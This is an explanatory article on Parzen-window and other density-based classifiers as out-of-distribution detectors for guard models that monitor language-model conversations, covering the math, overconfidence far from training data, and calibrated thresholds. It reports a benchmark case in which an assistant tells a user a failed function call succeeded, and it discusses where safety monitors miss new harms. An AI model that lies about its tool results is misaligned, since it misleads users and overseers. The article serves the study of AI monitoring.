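# Density-based and Parzen-window classifiers as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs and new kinds of unsafe model behaviour

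## What is a density-based classifier, and what counts as a novel unsafe behaviour?

A density-based classifier estimates how densely each class's training examples are packed in different parts of the input space. It compares these estimates at a new input and converts them into class probabilities. The Parzen-window classifier is the standard version for data whose distribution has no known shape. It places a small bump on every training example and averages the bumps. The same estimates also give the overall density of the training data at the new input. This density is low where training examples are scarce, so it is a natural candidate for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data.

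In AI safety, the inputs are mostly conversations with language models. Developers often pair an assistant with a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to mark prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Its labels can only cover harms that somebody has already thought of. A density estimate can detect unusual inputs without labels for the harms involved, so it might catch some of what the labels miss.

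### A lie about a failed function call

Assistants built on language models often act through function calls, in which the model writes a short structured request and outside software carries it out and returns a result. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model whose training data contain only successful function calls, all labelled safe. In one conversation from the paper's benchmark, a user asks for a gym playlist with three songs. The assistant issues the right call and the software returns an error, but the assistant then tells the user that the playlist is ready.

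Nothing in the labelled data connects function calls with harm, so the guard model is likely to classify the conversation as safe. An OOD detector might still flag it, because the training data contains no failed calls. The detector is meant to catch cases like this that the guard model misses, but how often real detectors do so has to be measured.

Even when the detector works, it is responding to the error and not necessarily to the lie, because the conversation would have been nearly as unfamiliar if the assistant had honestly reported the failure.

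### Unsafe is not the same as unfamiliar

An output can be unsafe, unlike the training data, and a kind of harm that the training examples lack. The table separates these three properties, using cases adapted from Feng and colleagues' published conversations.

| Case | Unsafe? | Unlike the training data? | New kind of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that ranks nations by intelligence, where the labelled data contain similar answers | Yes | No | No |
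| A knock-knock joke in Swahili, where the training data are in English | No | Yes | No |
| An answer to a request for help with sabotage, written in a simple letter cipher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code with a security hole, where the training data contain plenty of sound code of the same type | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| A false claim that a failed function call succeeded | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A new kind of harm may not look unusual. In the coding case, the assistant completes a small web application for tracking car repairs and puts a record number directly into a database command, which lets an attacker insert other commands. Feng and colleagues use insecure code as a strongly OOD test because it is so different from the harms in their training data. But if the training set were full of secure web code, the flawed answer would differ from harmless examples by only a few characters, and a detector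 that measures only overall resemblance would have little basis for flagging it.

The cipher case is the opposite, because the encoding is unusual but the harm, complying with a dangerous request, is among the most familiar. Flagging it is useful, but is not evidence that the detector has discovered a new category of harm.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent. For a vision system, a bicycle may be an unknown concept (semantic shift), while night-time changes how familiar objects look (covariate shift). The Swahili joke is close to pure covariate shift, since translation doesn't change the content.

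The lie about the playlist fits the definition of OOD data less well. In the usual classification setting, Yang and colleagues require that OOD test data share no labels with the training data. A guard model has only two labels, and the lie is a new type of behaviour within the existing label "unsafe". A detector's success with unfamiliar object classes therefore doesn't establish that it can spot unfamiliar harms.

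Calling an input novel doesn't imply that anything is wrong with it either. Yang and colleagues write that anomaly detection tends to treat its targets as erroneous or malicious, while novelty detection treats them as material to learn from. Their survey also defines an OOD input more practically, as one to which a model cannot or should not generalise. By that definition, whether the Swahili joke is OOD depends partly on the developer, who may well want the guard model to handle Swahili.

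### The Parzen estimate

Suppose that class c has n_c training examples, each a vector x_i of d numbers. The Parzen estimate of the class-conditional density, the density of inputs within that class, is

f_c(x) = (1/n_c) Σ K_h(x − x_i),

where the sum runs over the training examples of class c. K_h is the kernel, the bump on each example. It is nowhere negative and its total volume is one, so the average of the bumps is itself a proper density. The subscript h is the bandwidth, the width of the bump.

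The simplest kernel is a box. It equals 1/h^d when x_i lies inside a cube of side h centred on x, and zero otherwise. The estimate is then a count: the share of the class that falls inside the cube, divided by the cube's volume. The tutorial *Kernel density estimation via the Parzen-Rosenblatt window method* gives a case with ten points, three of them inside a cube of side one, for an estimated density of 0.3. A Gaussian kernel replaces the hard edge with a gradual decline:

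K_h(u) = (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖u‖² / 2h²).

Near examples then count for more than distant ones, and no example's influence ever falls quite to zero.

Choosing the bandwidth usually needs more care than choosing the shape of the kernel. The same tutorial draws 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian whose true density at the centre is 0.159. With a box of side 0.1, the estimate is 0.180, but the box holds only 18 points, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate considerably. With a box of side 1, the estimate drops to 0.148 because the box averages the peak with the lower density around it. The best width is about 0.55, but the tutorial finds it by comparing estimates with the true density, which is unknown in practice.

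A classifier's accuracy on known classes is weak evidence of how well its bandwidth ranks inputs that belong to none of them. The usual advice, to try several bandwidths and keep the one that gives the best classifier, is therefore doubtful for novelty detection.

The estimate converges to the true density as the data grow if the bandwidth shrinks, but slowly enough that the number of examples within one bandwidth of a point keeps rising. This guarantee is weak for finite data in many dimensions, because most regions of the space contain no examples.

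### From densities to class probabilities

Bayes' rule turns the class-conditional densities into a class probability, or posterior:

P(c | x) = π_c f_c(x) / Σ_k π_k f_k(x).

Here π_c is the prior probability of class c, commonly its share of the training set, and the sum runs over all known classes. The denominator is the input density,

p(x) = Σ_k π_k f_k(x),

the weighted sum of the class densities. If the priors are the training shares and every class has the same bandwidth, p(x) is simply the Parzen estimate for all the training data pooled together. Its negative logarithm can serve as a novelty score, a number that rises as an input looks less like the training data.

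An invented example shows how the class probability and the input density differ. Suppose 90% of the training examples are safe and 10% are unsafe, and the densities at some input are 0.02 for the safe class and 0.06 for the unsafe class. Weighting each density by its class's share of the examples gives 0.018 and 0.006, so the probability of "unsafe" is 0.25 and the input density is 0.024. If both class densities are a million times smaller at another input, the probability of "unsafe" is still 0.25, because the common factor cancels, but the input density falls to 0.000000024. The class probability can even approach certainty far from the data.

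Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of neural classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently give an airplane one of those labels if the airplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs. An ordinary input may also be ambiguous between two known classes. Uncertainty about the label therefore differs from uncertainty about the input's origin, and Li and colleagues argue that detectors based on the first cannot reliably measure the second. Their criticism also applies to distances between features, so replacing class probabilities with densities does not by itself solve the problem.

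### One Gaussian or many bumps

Many detectors replace the Parzen estimate with a single Gaussian for each class. Such a model needs only a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the class spreads in each direction. Its natural measure of strangeness is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For a fixed covariance, a Gaussian's negative log density equals D²/2 plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Ranking inputs by D for one class is therefore the same as ranking them by the density of that class's Gaussian. In the common version that Li and colleagues describe, an input's score depends on its distance to the nearest class mean.

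The difference matters when a class has several clusters. If the safe examples consist of cooking advice and programming help, with nothing in between, a single Gaussian peaks at the overall mean, which may lie in the empty gap. A Parzen estimate with a moderate bandwidth has two peaks and a valley in the gap. However, a Parzen classifier has to store the whole training set and, without shortcuts, use every example to score each new input, whereas a Gaussian model needs only its fitted parameters.

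Both methods need text to be converted into vectors first, usually embeddings. An embedding is the vector a neural network uses to represent an input, and it is often taken from one of the network's last layers. In all the formulas above, x is then the embedding, and the density is over embeddings. If a network gives two conversations the same embedding, no choice of kernel or bandwidth can separate them.

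The method is named after the statistician Emanuel Parzen, who published his analysis in 1962. Murray Rosenblatt had described it independently in 1956. D. F. Specht's probabilistic neural network, which dates from 1966, arranges the same classifier as a network of four layers. The input layer feeds a pattern layer with one unit for each training example, and each unit applies a kernel to the distance between its example and the new input. A summation layer adds up the results by class, and an output layer picks the class with the largest total. The network computes the terms needed to estimate the input density, but its output is only the winning class, not the size of that class's total.

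### How papers score a detector

A detector scores each input, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so an AUROC of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

The false positive rate at 95% recall is measured at a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of positives. It is the share of negatives that the detector also accepts at that threshold. A detector can have a high AUROC and still do poorly on this measure. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), a baseline detector is tested on distinguishing CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from cropped images in another collection. Its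 AUROC is 95.3%, but its false positive rate at 95% recall is 34.7%.

The meaning of that second figure depends on which class is positive, and papers differ. In the 2017 paper the in-distribution class is positive, so 34.7% of the OOD images are wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the in-distribution ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD examples as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) again treats the in-distribution class as positive. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the score's sign is also flipped, but it changes the false positive rate at 95% recall, and one version of that rate can't be calculated from the other without more of the ROC curve.

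For a deployed monitor, it is often more useful to fix the false positive rate and measure recall. Feng and colleagues choose a threshold t such that only 1% of safe, in-distribution conversations score above it. Recall is then the share of unsafe conversations that score above t. In these terms, the image detector that misses 34.7% of unfamiliar images while accepting 95% of familiar ones has a recall of 65.3% at a 5% false positive rate. On a service with a million safe conversations a day, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 false alarms a day, and a 1% rate would mean 10,000.

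Those calculations assume that the safe conversations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Feng and colleagues' 1% limit excludes harmless but unusual conversations, so a monitor can meet it and still flag far more than 1% of harmless conversations in Swahili.

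## What happens to the class probability far from the training data?

With a Gaussian kernel, a Parzen classifier usually becomes more certain as an input moves away from all its training data. Both class densities fall towards zero, but one nearly always falls much faster than the other, and the class probability depends only on their ratio.

### The nearest example of each class decides

Suppose there are two classes, safe and unsafe, with the same bandwidth h, and each class's prior is its share of the training set. The constants in Bayes' rule then cancel, and the odds in favour of "safe" are a ratio of two sums:

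P(safe | x) / P(unsafe | x) = Σ_safe exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²) / Σ_unsafe exp(−‖x − x_j‖² / 2h²).

Let d_safe be the distance from x to the nearest safe example and d_unsafe the distance to the nearest unsafe one. The largest term in the upper sum is exp(−d_safe² / 2h²), so the whole sum is at least that large and at most n_safe times as large. The unsafe sum has matching limits. Taking logarithms gives

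log odds of "safe" = (d_unsafe² − d_safe²) / 2h² + r,

where r lies between −log n_unsafe and log n_safe. With 10,000 examples in each class, r is never more than about 9.2 in either direction. Far from the data it usually shrinks to nothing, because the nearest example outweighs all the others in its class. The term with the distances has no such limit.

Its growth is easiest to see along a ray. Let x = tv, where v is a fixed direction of length one and t is the distance travelled from the origin. The squared distance to an example x_i is t² − 2t(v·x_i) + ‖x_i‖². The t² is the same for every example, so it cancels when one squared distance is subtracted from another. What remains is

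(d_unsafe² − d_safe²) / 2h² = t(m_safe − m_unsafe) / h² + constant,

where m_c is the largest value of v·x_i in class c, which measures how far that class extends in the direction v. The log odds therefore grow in a straight line, and the class probability approaches 0 or 1 exponentially fast. The exceptions are directions in which both classes extend equally far.

The classifier assigns a distant input to the class with the outermost training example in that direction. If the safe examples surround the unsafe ones, as they might when the safe data cover many ordinary topics, it labels every sufficiently distant input safe. A single mislabelled example at the edge of the data can determine the predicted class for a whole range of directions.

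### Four points on a line

With two safe examples at 0 and 1, two unsafe examples at 3 and 4, h = 1 and equal priors, the classes tie at x = 2. At x = −10, the nearest safe example is 10 away and the nearest unsafe one is 13 away, so the log odds of "safe" are (169 − 100)/2 = 34.5 and the probability of "unsafe" is about 10⁻¹⁵. At x = 10, the distances are 9 and 6, so the log odds of "unsafe" are 22.5 and its probability is within 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. Each further unit outwards multiplies the odds of the more probable class by e³, or about 20.

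At x = 0, where there is a safe training example, the classifier gives "unsafe” a probability of 0.7%. It is therefore far more certain at x = −10, where it has no data, than at a labelled example. The input density does reflect the lack of data, falling from 0.16 at x = 0 to about 2 × 10⁻²³ at x = −10.

This can happen at finite distances, because the effect depends on distance measured in bandwidths. Some systems scale every embedding to length one, so no two embeddings are more than 2 apart. Even then, with a bandwidth of h = 0.1, an embedding at distance 1.0 from the nearest safe example and 1.1 from the nearest unsafe one has log odds of (1.21 − 1.00)/0.02 = 10.5 in favour of "safe". If those two examples dominate their sums, the probability of "unsafe" is below 0.003%, although the two distances differ by only 0.1.

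### The wider kernel wins

If the classes have different bandwidths, the t² terms no longer cancel. Far out along any ray, the log odds of "safe" are roughly

(t² / 2)(1 / h_unsafe² − 1 / h_safe²).

Far from the training data, the class with the wider kernel is more probable in every direction, and its log odds grow with the square of the distance. If the safe class has the wider kernel, the classifier labels such inputs safe.

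Developers can end up with unequal bandwidths without intending the effect on remote inputs. Common rules of thumb set the bandwidth without regard to harm, making it wider for a class that is more spread out or has fewer examples. Unsafe examples are often scarce, so such a rule could lead the classifier to label every remote input "unsafe". A very varied safe class could have the opposite effect.

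The table gives the probability of "unsafe" for the same four points under different kernels, where u is the distance to a training example.

| Kernel | x = −10 | x = 0 | x = 2 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, h = 1 for both classes | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.7% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Gaussian, h = 1 for safe and 1.5 for unsafe | Over 99.99% | 6% | 52% | Nearly 100% |
| Proportional to 1/(1 + u²) | 38% | 10% | 50% | 68% |
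| Box of side 1 | Undefined | 0% | Undefined | Undefined |

Widening the unsafe kernel from 1 to 1.5 hardly changes the answer at x = 2 but reverses it at x = −10.

The kernel 1/(1 + u²) has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian. Doubling a large distance divides it by about four, whereas a Gaussian shrinks by a factor that grows with distance. At x = −10 the three extra units to the unsafe examples matter less, and the probability of "safe" is 62%. At x = −100 it is 51%, and it approaches the prior as x moves further away. Unequal widths also distort the result less than they do with a Gaussian. With widths of 1 and 1.5, the probability of "unsafe" tends to 60% instead of the Gaussian's 100%. However, the heavy tail makes the classifier less decisive near the data, where it gives a 10% probability of "unsafe" even on top of a safe example.

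A compact kernel, such as the box, is exactly zero beyond a certain distance. Where no training example is within that distance, both class densities are zero and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. This also happens at x = 2, in the gap between the classes, so the software needs an extra rule for such inputs. Rounding can cause the same problem with Gaussian kernels. In standard double-precision arithmetic, exp(−d²/2h²) becomes zero once d exceeds about 39 bandwidths. A program that divides the densities directly then gets 0/0, while one that works with logarithms reports near-certainty.

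### Neural networks and random forests

Most neural classifiers also become highly confident far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there, so the gaps between class scores grow in proportion to distance. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so as the gaps grow, the probability of the highest-scoring class approaches 1.

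The theorem covers almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same linear coefficients within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The Parzen classifier with a shared bandwidth behaves in much the same way, because wherever the nearest safe and unsafe examples stay the same, the difference between the squared distances from x to them is also linear in x.

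Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't remove the effect. Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by a fixed number, so the log odds grow more slowly but still grow. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the classifier has high confidence on these inputs. However, the theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues note that its construction can in principle still yield confident predictions on images.

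Their paper also proves the opposite result for radial basis function (RBF) networks, which add up Gaussian bumps as a Parzen classifier does. An RBF network applies softmax to the sums instead of taking their ratio. Far from the data every sum is close to zero, e⁰ is 1 for every class, and so the K classes get nearly equal probabilities. The class probabilities are guaranteed to lie within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

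r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε)).

Here γ equals 1/(2h²) for a bandwidth h, and α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights on the bumps. If each of the four points on the line has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, α is 4. The probability of "unsafe" is then within one percentage point of 50% at any input more than 3.3 units from the nearest example. At x = −10, applying softmax to the bumps gives almost exactly 50%, whereas taking their ratio gave 10⁻¹⁵.

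Random forests are overconfident for a different reason. Each decision tree uses thresholds to divide the input space into cells, and outputs each class's share of the training points in the cell where an input falls. A tree trained on the four points might split at 2, and would then give −10, −1,000 and −1,000,000 the same 100% probability of being safe. Because the outermost cells extend indefinitely, the tree's confidence stays constant beyond the edge of the data instead of rising with distance.

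*Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu et al., 2022) compares neural networks and random forests with repaired versions of each. In an earlier version of the paper, the classifiers are trained on five artificial two-class patterns inside a square of side 2 and tested on the surrounding area, out to a square of side 10. As OOD detectors, the neural networks have AUROCs between 2% and 33%. This is worse than chance, and consistent with the networks being more confident outside the training square than inside it. The random forests range from 29% to 86%. The repaired versions all reach at least 97%, but the data are two-dimensional and the OOD test inputs lie outside the training square by construction.

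### Adding a constant to every class density

The repair used by Dey and colleagues adds the same small constant δ to each class density:

P(c | x) = π_c(f_c(x) + δ) / Σ_k π_k(f_k(x) + δ).

The constant δ is too small to matter near the data, but far away the estimated densities fall well below it and the class probabilities return to the priors π_c. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and the Gaussian kernel on the four points, the probability of "unsafe" is 1.4% at x = −4, 36% at x = −5 and 50% at x = −6. δ thus acts like a soft threshold on density, and a smaller δ moves the transition further from the data.

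Unlike an ordinary Parzen classifier, the full method starts from a trained random forest or ReLU network. It keeps the regions that contain training examples and fits one Gaussian to the examples in each. For a new input, it finds the nearest region by a "geodesic" distance, which is one minus the share of trees, or of paths through the network, that treat two inputs identically. It uses only that region's Gaussian, weighted for each class by the share of the class's examples that fall in the region. Dey and colleagues call the two versions kernel density forests and kernel density networks.

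Both classes share the selected region's Gaussian, so without the constant δ the Gaussian would cancel from Bayes' rule. The output would then be the class shares in the region, however distant the input, as with an ordinary decision tree. With δ, the Gaussian affects the class probability only through its size relative to δ.

Dey and colleagues prove that the output tends to the class priors as the Euclidean distance to the nearest training example goes to infinity. They don't guarantee that the output will be within a given margin of the priors at any particular distance, and they argue that no such guarantee could hold for every training distribution. They set δ to b/log(n), where b is a constant and n is the size of the training set. This shrinks so slowly that going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it.

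The guarantee also depends on the space in which the method measures distance. For images, Dey and colleagues first run an encoder, a network that converts each image into an embedding, and then fit their method to the embeddings. The theorem therefore applies to images whose embeddings are far from those of the training data. It does not cover an entirely new kind of image if the encoder places that image near the training examples.

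In the image tests, the loss of accuracy seems small, from 98.1% to 97.5% for a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The AUROC for telling those photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 other classes, rises from 88% to 95%. This improvement is encouraging for finite distances, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) leaves the Parzen class probability unchanged and adds a separate uncertainty term that rises as the input density falls.

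### Modelling the out-of-distribution data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, add a density model for everything outside the task. Let p_in and p_out be the estimated densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs, and let M be the number of classes. Their combined class probability is

P(c | x) = [P_in(c | x) p_in(x) + (λ/M) p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)],

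where P_in is the ordinary network's class probability and λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs. The model assigns every class a probability of 1/M whenever an input is OOD. The output is therefore a weighted average of the network's answer and a uniform one, and the weights depend on which density is larger. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so neither does the predicted label.

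Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians. The guarantee requires every Gaussian in the OOD model to be wider than every Gaussian in the in-distribution model. Meinke and Hein enforce this at each training step by making the OOD widths at least twice the largest in-distribution width. They deliberately use the effect that made the wider unsafe kernel dominate at x = −10, but here the wider kernels belong to a model that gives every class equal probability.

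On the four-point line, suppose p_in is the Parzen estimate with h = 1 and p_out is a single Gaussian centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 5. With λ = 1, the probability of "unsafe" becomes 50% at x = −10, but at x = 0 it rises from 0.7% to 16% because the broad OOD model also covers the training data. Reducing λ to 0.01 lowers the probability at x = 0 to 0.9% and leaves it at 50% at x = −10. Meinke and Hein say that λ should in principle reflect how harmful overconfident predictions are, but they fix it at 1 in their experiments.

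For any chosen ε, their theorem gives an explicit distance, calculated from the fitted Gaussians, beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/M. A further result bounds the confidence throughout a ball around a given input. Distances are calculated between the pixel values of images, rescaled by the covariance of the training data, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an encoder. Text has no direct equivalent of pixel space, so a guard model that used this method would again depend on its encoder.

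Meinke and Hein test the bound on images of random noise. For each of 200 noise images, they find the largest ball in which their method can't assign any class more than 1.1 times the uniform probability. They then search that ball for the image on which each competing detector is most confident. The search succeeds if the detector rates the altered noise as more familiar than the median genuine image. It succeeds every time on all five datasets, both against an ordinary network and against a detector that uses Mahalanobis distances between the network's features. A detector can therefore measure distance correctly and still fail, because small pixel changes move the features close to the training data. The certified method never fails, as the bound guarantees, but its test error on CIFAR-100 rises from 23.3% to 25.9%.

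The guarantee seems to matter much less on ordinary photographs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, the certified method has an AUROC of 94.2%, against 87.3% for the unmodified network. But outlier exposure, which offers no certificate, reaches 95.3%. It trains a network to be uncertain on a large collection of outside images. The certified method learns from the same collection, which probably explains most of both methods' gain over the unmodified network. With the datasets reversed, the certified method reaches only 80.2%, against 78.6% for the unmodified network. Unfamiliar photographs of real objects are much harder to separate from the training data than random noise.

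### Why "50% unsafe" is not evidence of harm

A repaired classifier is a better monitor because it no longer assigns a falsely reassuring 10⁻¹⁵ probability of harm where it has no data. But the classifier's design determines the probability it assigns instead, regardless of whether the remote input is harmful. A Swahili joke and a lie about a failed function call would get the same probability if both were far enough from the training embeddings.

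Under the repair by Dey and colleagues, the probability of each class far from the training data is that class's share of the training set. If half the examples are unsafe, the classifier gives a remote input a 50% probability of being unsafe. If the developer adds safe examples until only a tenth of the set is unsafe, the probability for the same input falls to 10%, although nothing new is known about that input.

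When the output is uniform, the total probability of harm depends just as heavily on how the developer divides the labels. A guard model with one safe class and ten harmful classes would give each class a probability of 1/11, so the total probability of harm would be 91%. Merging the ten harmful classes into a single "unsafe" class would reduce the total to 50%.

Dey and colleagues describe their outputs as calibrated outside the training distribution, but they measure calibration error there as the average gap between the highest class probability and the highest prior. Their OOD inputs have no class labels, so this measure can't compare the stated probabilities with how often each class occurs. They also asked people to estimate class probabilities for points on simple two-class diagrams, and the 126 participants whose answers they kept gave averages near 50% far from the data. This supports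 returning to the prior as a sensible response to ignorance, but the two classes were equally common, so the prior and an even split were both 50%.

On the repaired four-point line, the probability of "unsafe" is 50% both at x = 2, where the training examples support the two classes equally, and at x = −10, where they support neither. A 50% probability can therefore mean either a tie or a lack of evidence. If ordinary safe conversations seldom score above 5%, a monitor could send both cases to a reviewer. Estimating the chance of harm at x = −10 would require evidence about how often such unfamiliar inputs are harmful.

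## Can the estimated density itself serve as a warning?

The input density p(x) becomes small far from the training data, even where the class probability approaches 1. A monitor can therefore reject every input whose density is below a threshold t. Rejecting an input means withholding the automatic verdict and sending the case to a human reviewer or a slower check. In the four-point example, with safe inputs at 0 and 1 and unsafe ones at 3 and 4, a threshold of 0.001 accepts inputs from about −3 to 7 and rejects the rest.

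### Two reasons to reject an input

A classifier may also reject an input because the two classes are almost equally probable. Let η be the probability of "unsafe", and suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of λ. The classifier should answer only if its probability of being wrong, min(η, 1 − η), is at most λ. With λ = 0.1, it rejects every input for which η lies between 10% and 90%.

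This rule rejects x = 2, where η is 50%, but the density rule accepts it because the density there is 0.148, almost as high as the 0.161 at the labelled example at 0. At x = −10, this rule accepts the input and the density rule rejects it. Labelling some examples near −10 would probably settle the class there, but the tie at x = 2 could remain however much data is added if reviewers disagree about such cases or the embedding doesn't separate safe cases from unsafe ones.

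The density rule assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. In *Parzen-Window Network Intrusion Detectors*, Yeung and Chow (2002) start from Bayes' rule, under which an input counts as novel if the density of novel inputs there, multiplied by their prior probability, exceeds the same product for normal inputs. This reduces to a fixed threshold on the normal density only if the density of novel inputs is the same everywhere. Nobody knows how new harms are distributed, so an even spread is a convenient default.

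Whether points are spread evenly also depends on the coordinates. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000) points out that a nonlinear change of coordinates changes the density values. Stretching a region of embedding space lowers the density there without losing information. Two encoders that preserve the same information can therefore rank the same conversations differently by density.

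Novel inputs may also overlap with normal ones, in which case a density threshold misses them. *Outlier detection with partial information* (D'Alimonte and Cornford, 2007) shows this on artificial data drawn from a known background process and an unknown second process. As the two distributions move closer together, a standard novelty detector assigns too much of the data to the background.

Their alternative estimates the largest share of a batch of new data that could have come from the background. It then assigns a value to the background only if the background accounts for at least half of the batch's density at that value. Suppose the background density at some point is 0.10, the background makes up at most 90% of the batch, and the batch's density there is 0.30. The background then accounts for at most 0.09 of the 0.30, which is less than half, so the method flags the point even if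 such values were common in training. A monitor could use the same idea to detect a sudden cluster of similar conversations. The published version handles only one variable, and it too overestimates the background's share when the two distributions nearly coincide.

### Oil pipelines and network traffic

Engineers used density as a warning long before language models. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) examined industrial neural networks, which are hard to certify because nobody can show that they will remain reliable in routine use. He treated novel input as a major potential source of error and studied how the reliability of a network's output varies with the novelty of its input. He applied this to monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) describes these pipelines, which carry a mixture of oil, water and gas,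 and the aim of monitoring them non-intrusively.

In Bishop's problem, a novel input is a reason to distrust the neural network's answer, but it does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong in the pipe. Yeung and Chow draw the stronger conclusion that an unusual network connection is probably an attack.

They used data from the KDD Cup 1999, a public intrusion-detection contest. Each record describes one connection and had 119 dimensions after they converted its symbolic features into binary ones. They placed Gaussian kernels on 30,000 randomly chosen normal connections and used no attacks. They set the threshold at the density that 1% of a separate set of 30,000 normal connections fell below. They averaged the results over three random draws of the training set and compared them with the contest winner, an ensemble of decision trees that learned from labelled attacks.

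| Connections flagged | Parzen estimate, normal data only | Contest winner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (false alarms) | 2.62% | 0.55% |
| Probing for weaknesses | 99.17% | 87.73% |
| Denial of service | 96.71% | 97.69% |
| User gaining administrator rights | 93.57% | 26.32% |
| Outsider gaining local access | 31.17% | 10.27% |

The result for users gaining administrator rights is impressive for a detector that had never seen an attack. However, the winner raised about a fifth as many false alarms, and a stricter threshold would have made the Parzen detector miss some of the attacks it caught. The contest also rewarded naming the type of attack, which the Parzen detector doesn't attempt. Under the contest's scoring, adapted to a choice between normal and intrusive, the average penalty was 0.2024 for the Parzen detector and 0.2263 for the winner. That scoring penalises misses most heavily for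 the last two categories in the table.

Even the Parzen detector missed more than two thirds of the attempts to gain local access from outside. Many of those connections must have looked much like normal ones in the 119 features.

An unexpectedly high false alarm rate can also suggest that normal inputs have changed. Yeung and Chow set their threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, but the detector flagged 2.62% of the normal test connections. They used 30,000 connections to set the threshold, so sampling error should move the rate by only about 0.06 percentage points. The normal traffic in the test set had probably changed.

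### The one-class support vector machine

A Parzen detector has to keep every training example. The one-class support vector machine of Schölkopf and colleagues usually keeps only some of them. It accepts an input x if

Σ α_i k(x_i, x) ≥ ρ,

where k is a kernel such as the Gaussian, ρ is a threshold, and the weights α_i are nonnegative and sum to one. A Parzen estimate would give all n examples the same weight, 1/n. The support vector machine instead chooses the weights that minimise

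½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j), with every α_i at most 1/(νn).

The sum is large when two similar examples both have large weights, so minimising it moves weight away from crowded regions and towards the edge of the data. Many examples end up with zero weight, and the detector can discard them.

The user sets ν between 0 and 1. It is an upper limit on the share of training examples that fall outside the accepted region and a lower limit on the share that have a positive weight. With 10,000 safe examples and ν = 0.01, at most 100 examples fall outside and at least 100 have a positive weight. As ν approaches 1, the cap on each weight approaches 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Because the weights must sum to one, they become equal, and with a normalised kernel the detector becomes a Parzen estimate with a threshold.

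Schölkopf and colleagues argue that a novelty detector needs only a region that contains most of the data, and that finding this region is easier than estimating the density everywhere. But the region still depends on the kernel's width, which the user must choose. The method's parameter ν limits the fraction of outliers among the training examples, but it doesn't limit the rate of false alarms on future inputs.

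In one experiment, they searched a standard set of handwritten digits for atypical images and wrong labels. To make wrong labels detectable, they had to append each digit's label to its image, because a clear picture of a 3 is ordinary unless it is labeled 8. Similarly, the assistant's claim that a playlist is ready is strange only because of the error message that came before it. A detector that embeds only the assistant's last reply can't detect that mismatch.

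### A threshold with a known false alarm rate

A density value such as 10⁻⁷ has no fixed meaning, because it depends on the bandwidth and the number of dimensions. Held-out safe data provide a scale. The developer fits the density on one part of the safe data, sets aside another part of n examples for calibration, and computes a novelty score for each, such as s_i = −log p(x_i). For a new input with score s, the conformal p-value is

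(1 + number of calibration scores s_i ≥ s) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. Yeung and Chow's threshold is nearly the same procedure, except that the conformal version also counts the new input itself, which makes the limit exact for any number of calibration scores.

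The calibration examples must be separate from those used to fit the density. Each training example has a bump centred on it, which inflates its own estimated density. On the four-point line, the bump at x = 0 supplies 62% of the estimate there, so a threshold set on the training points would be too strict for new inputs.

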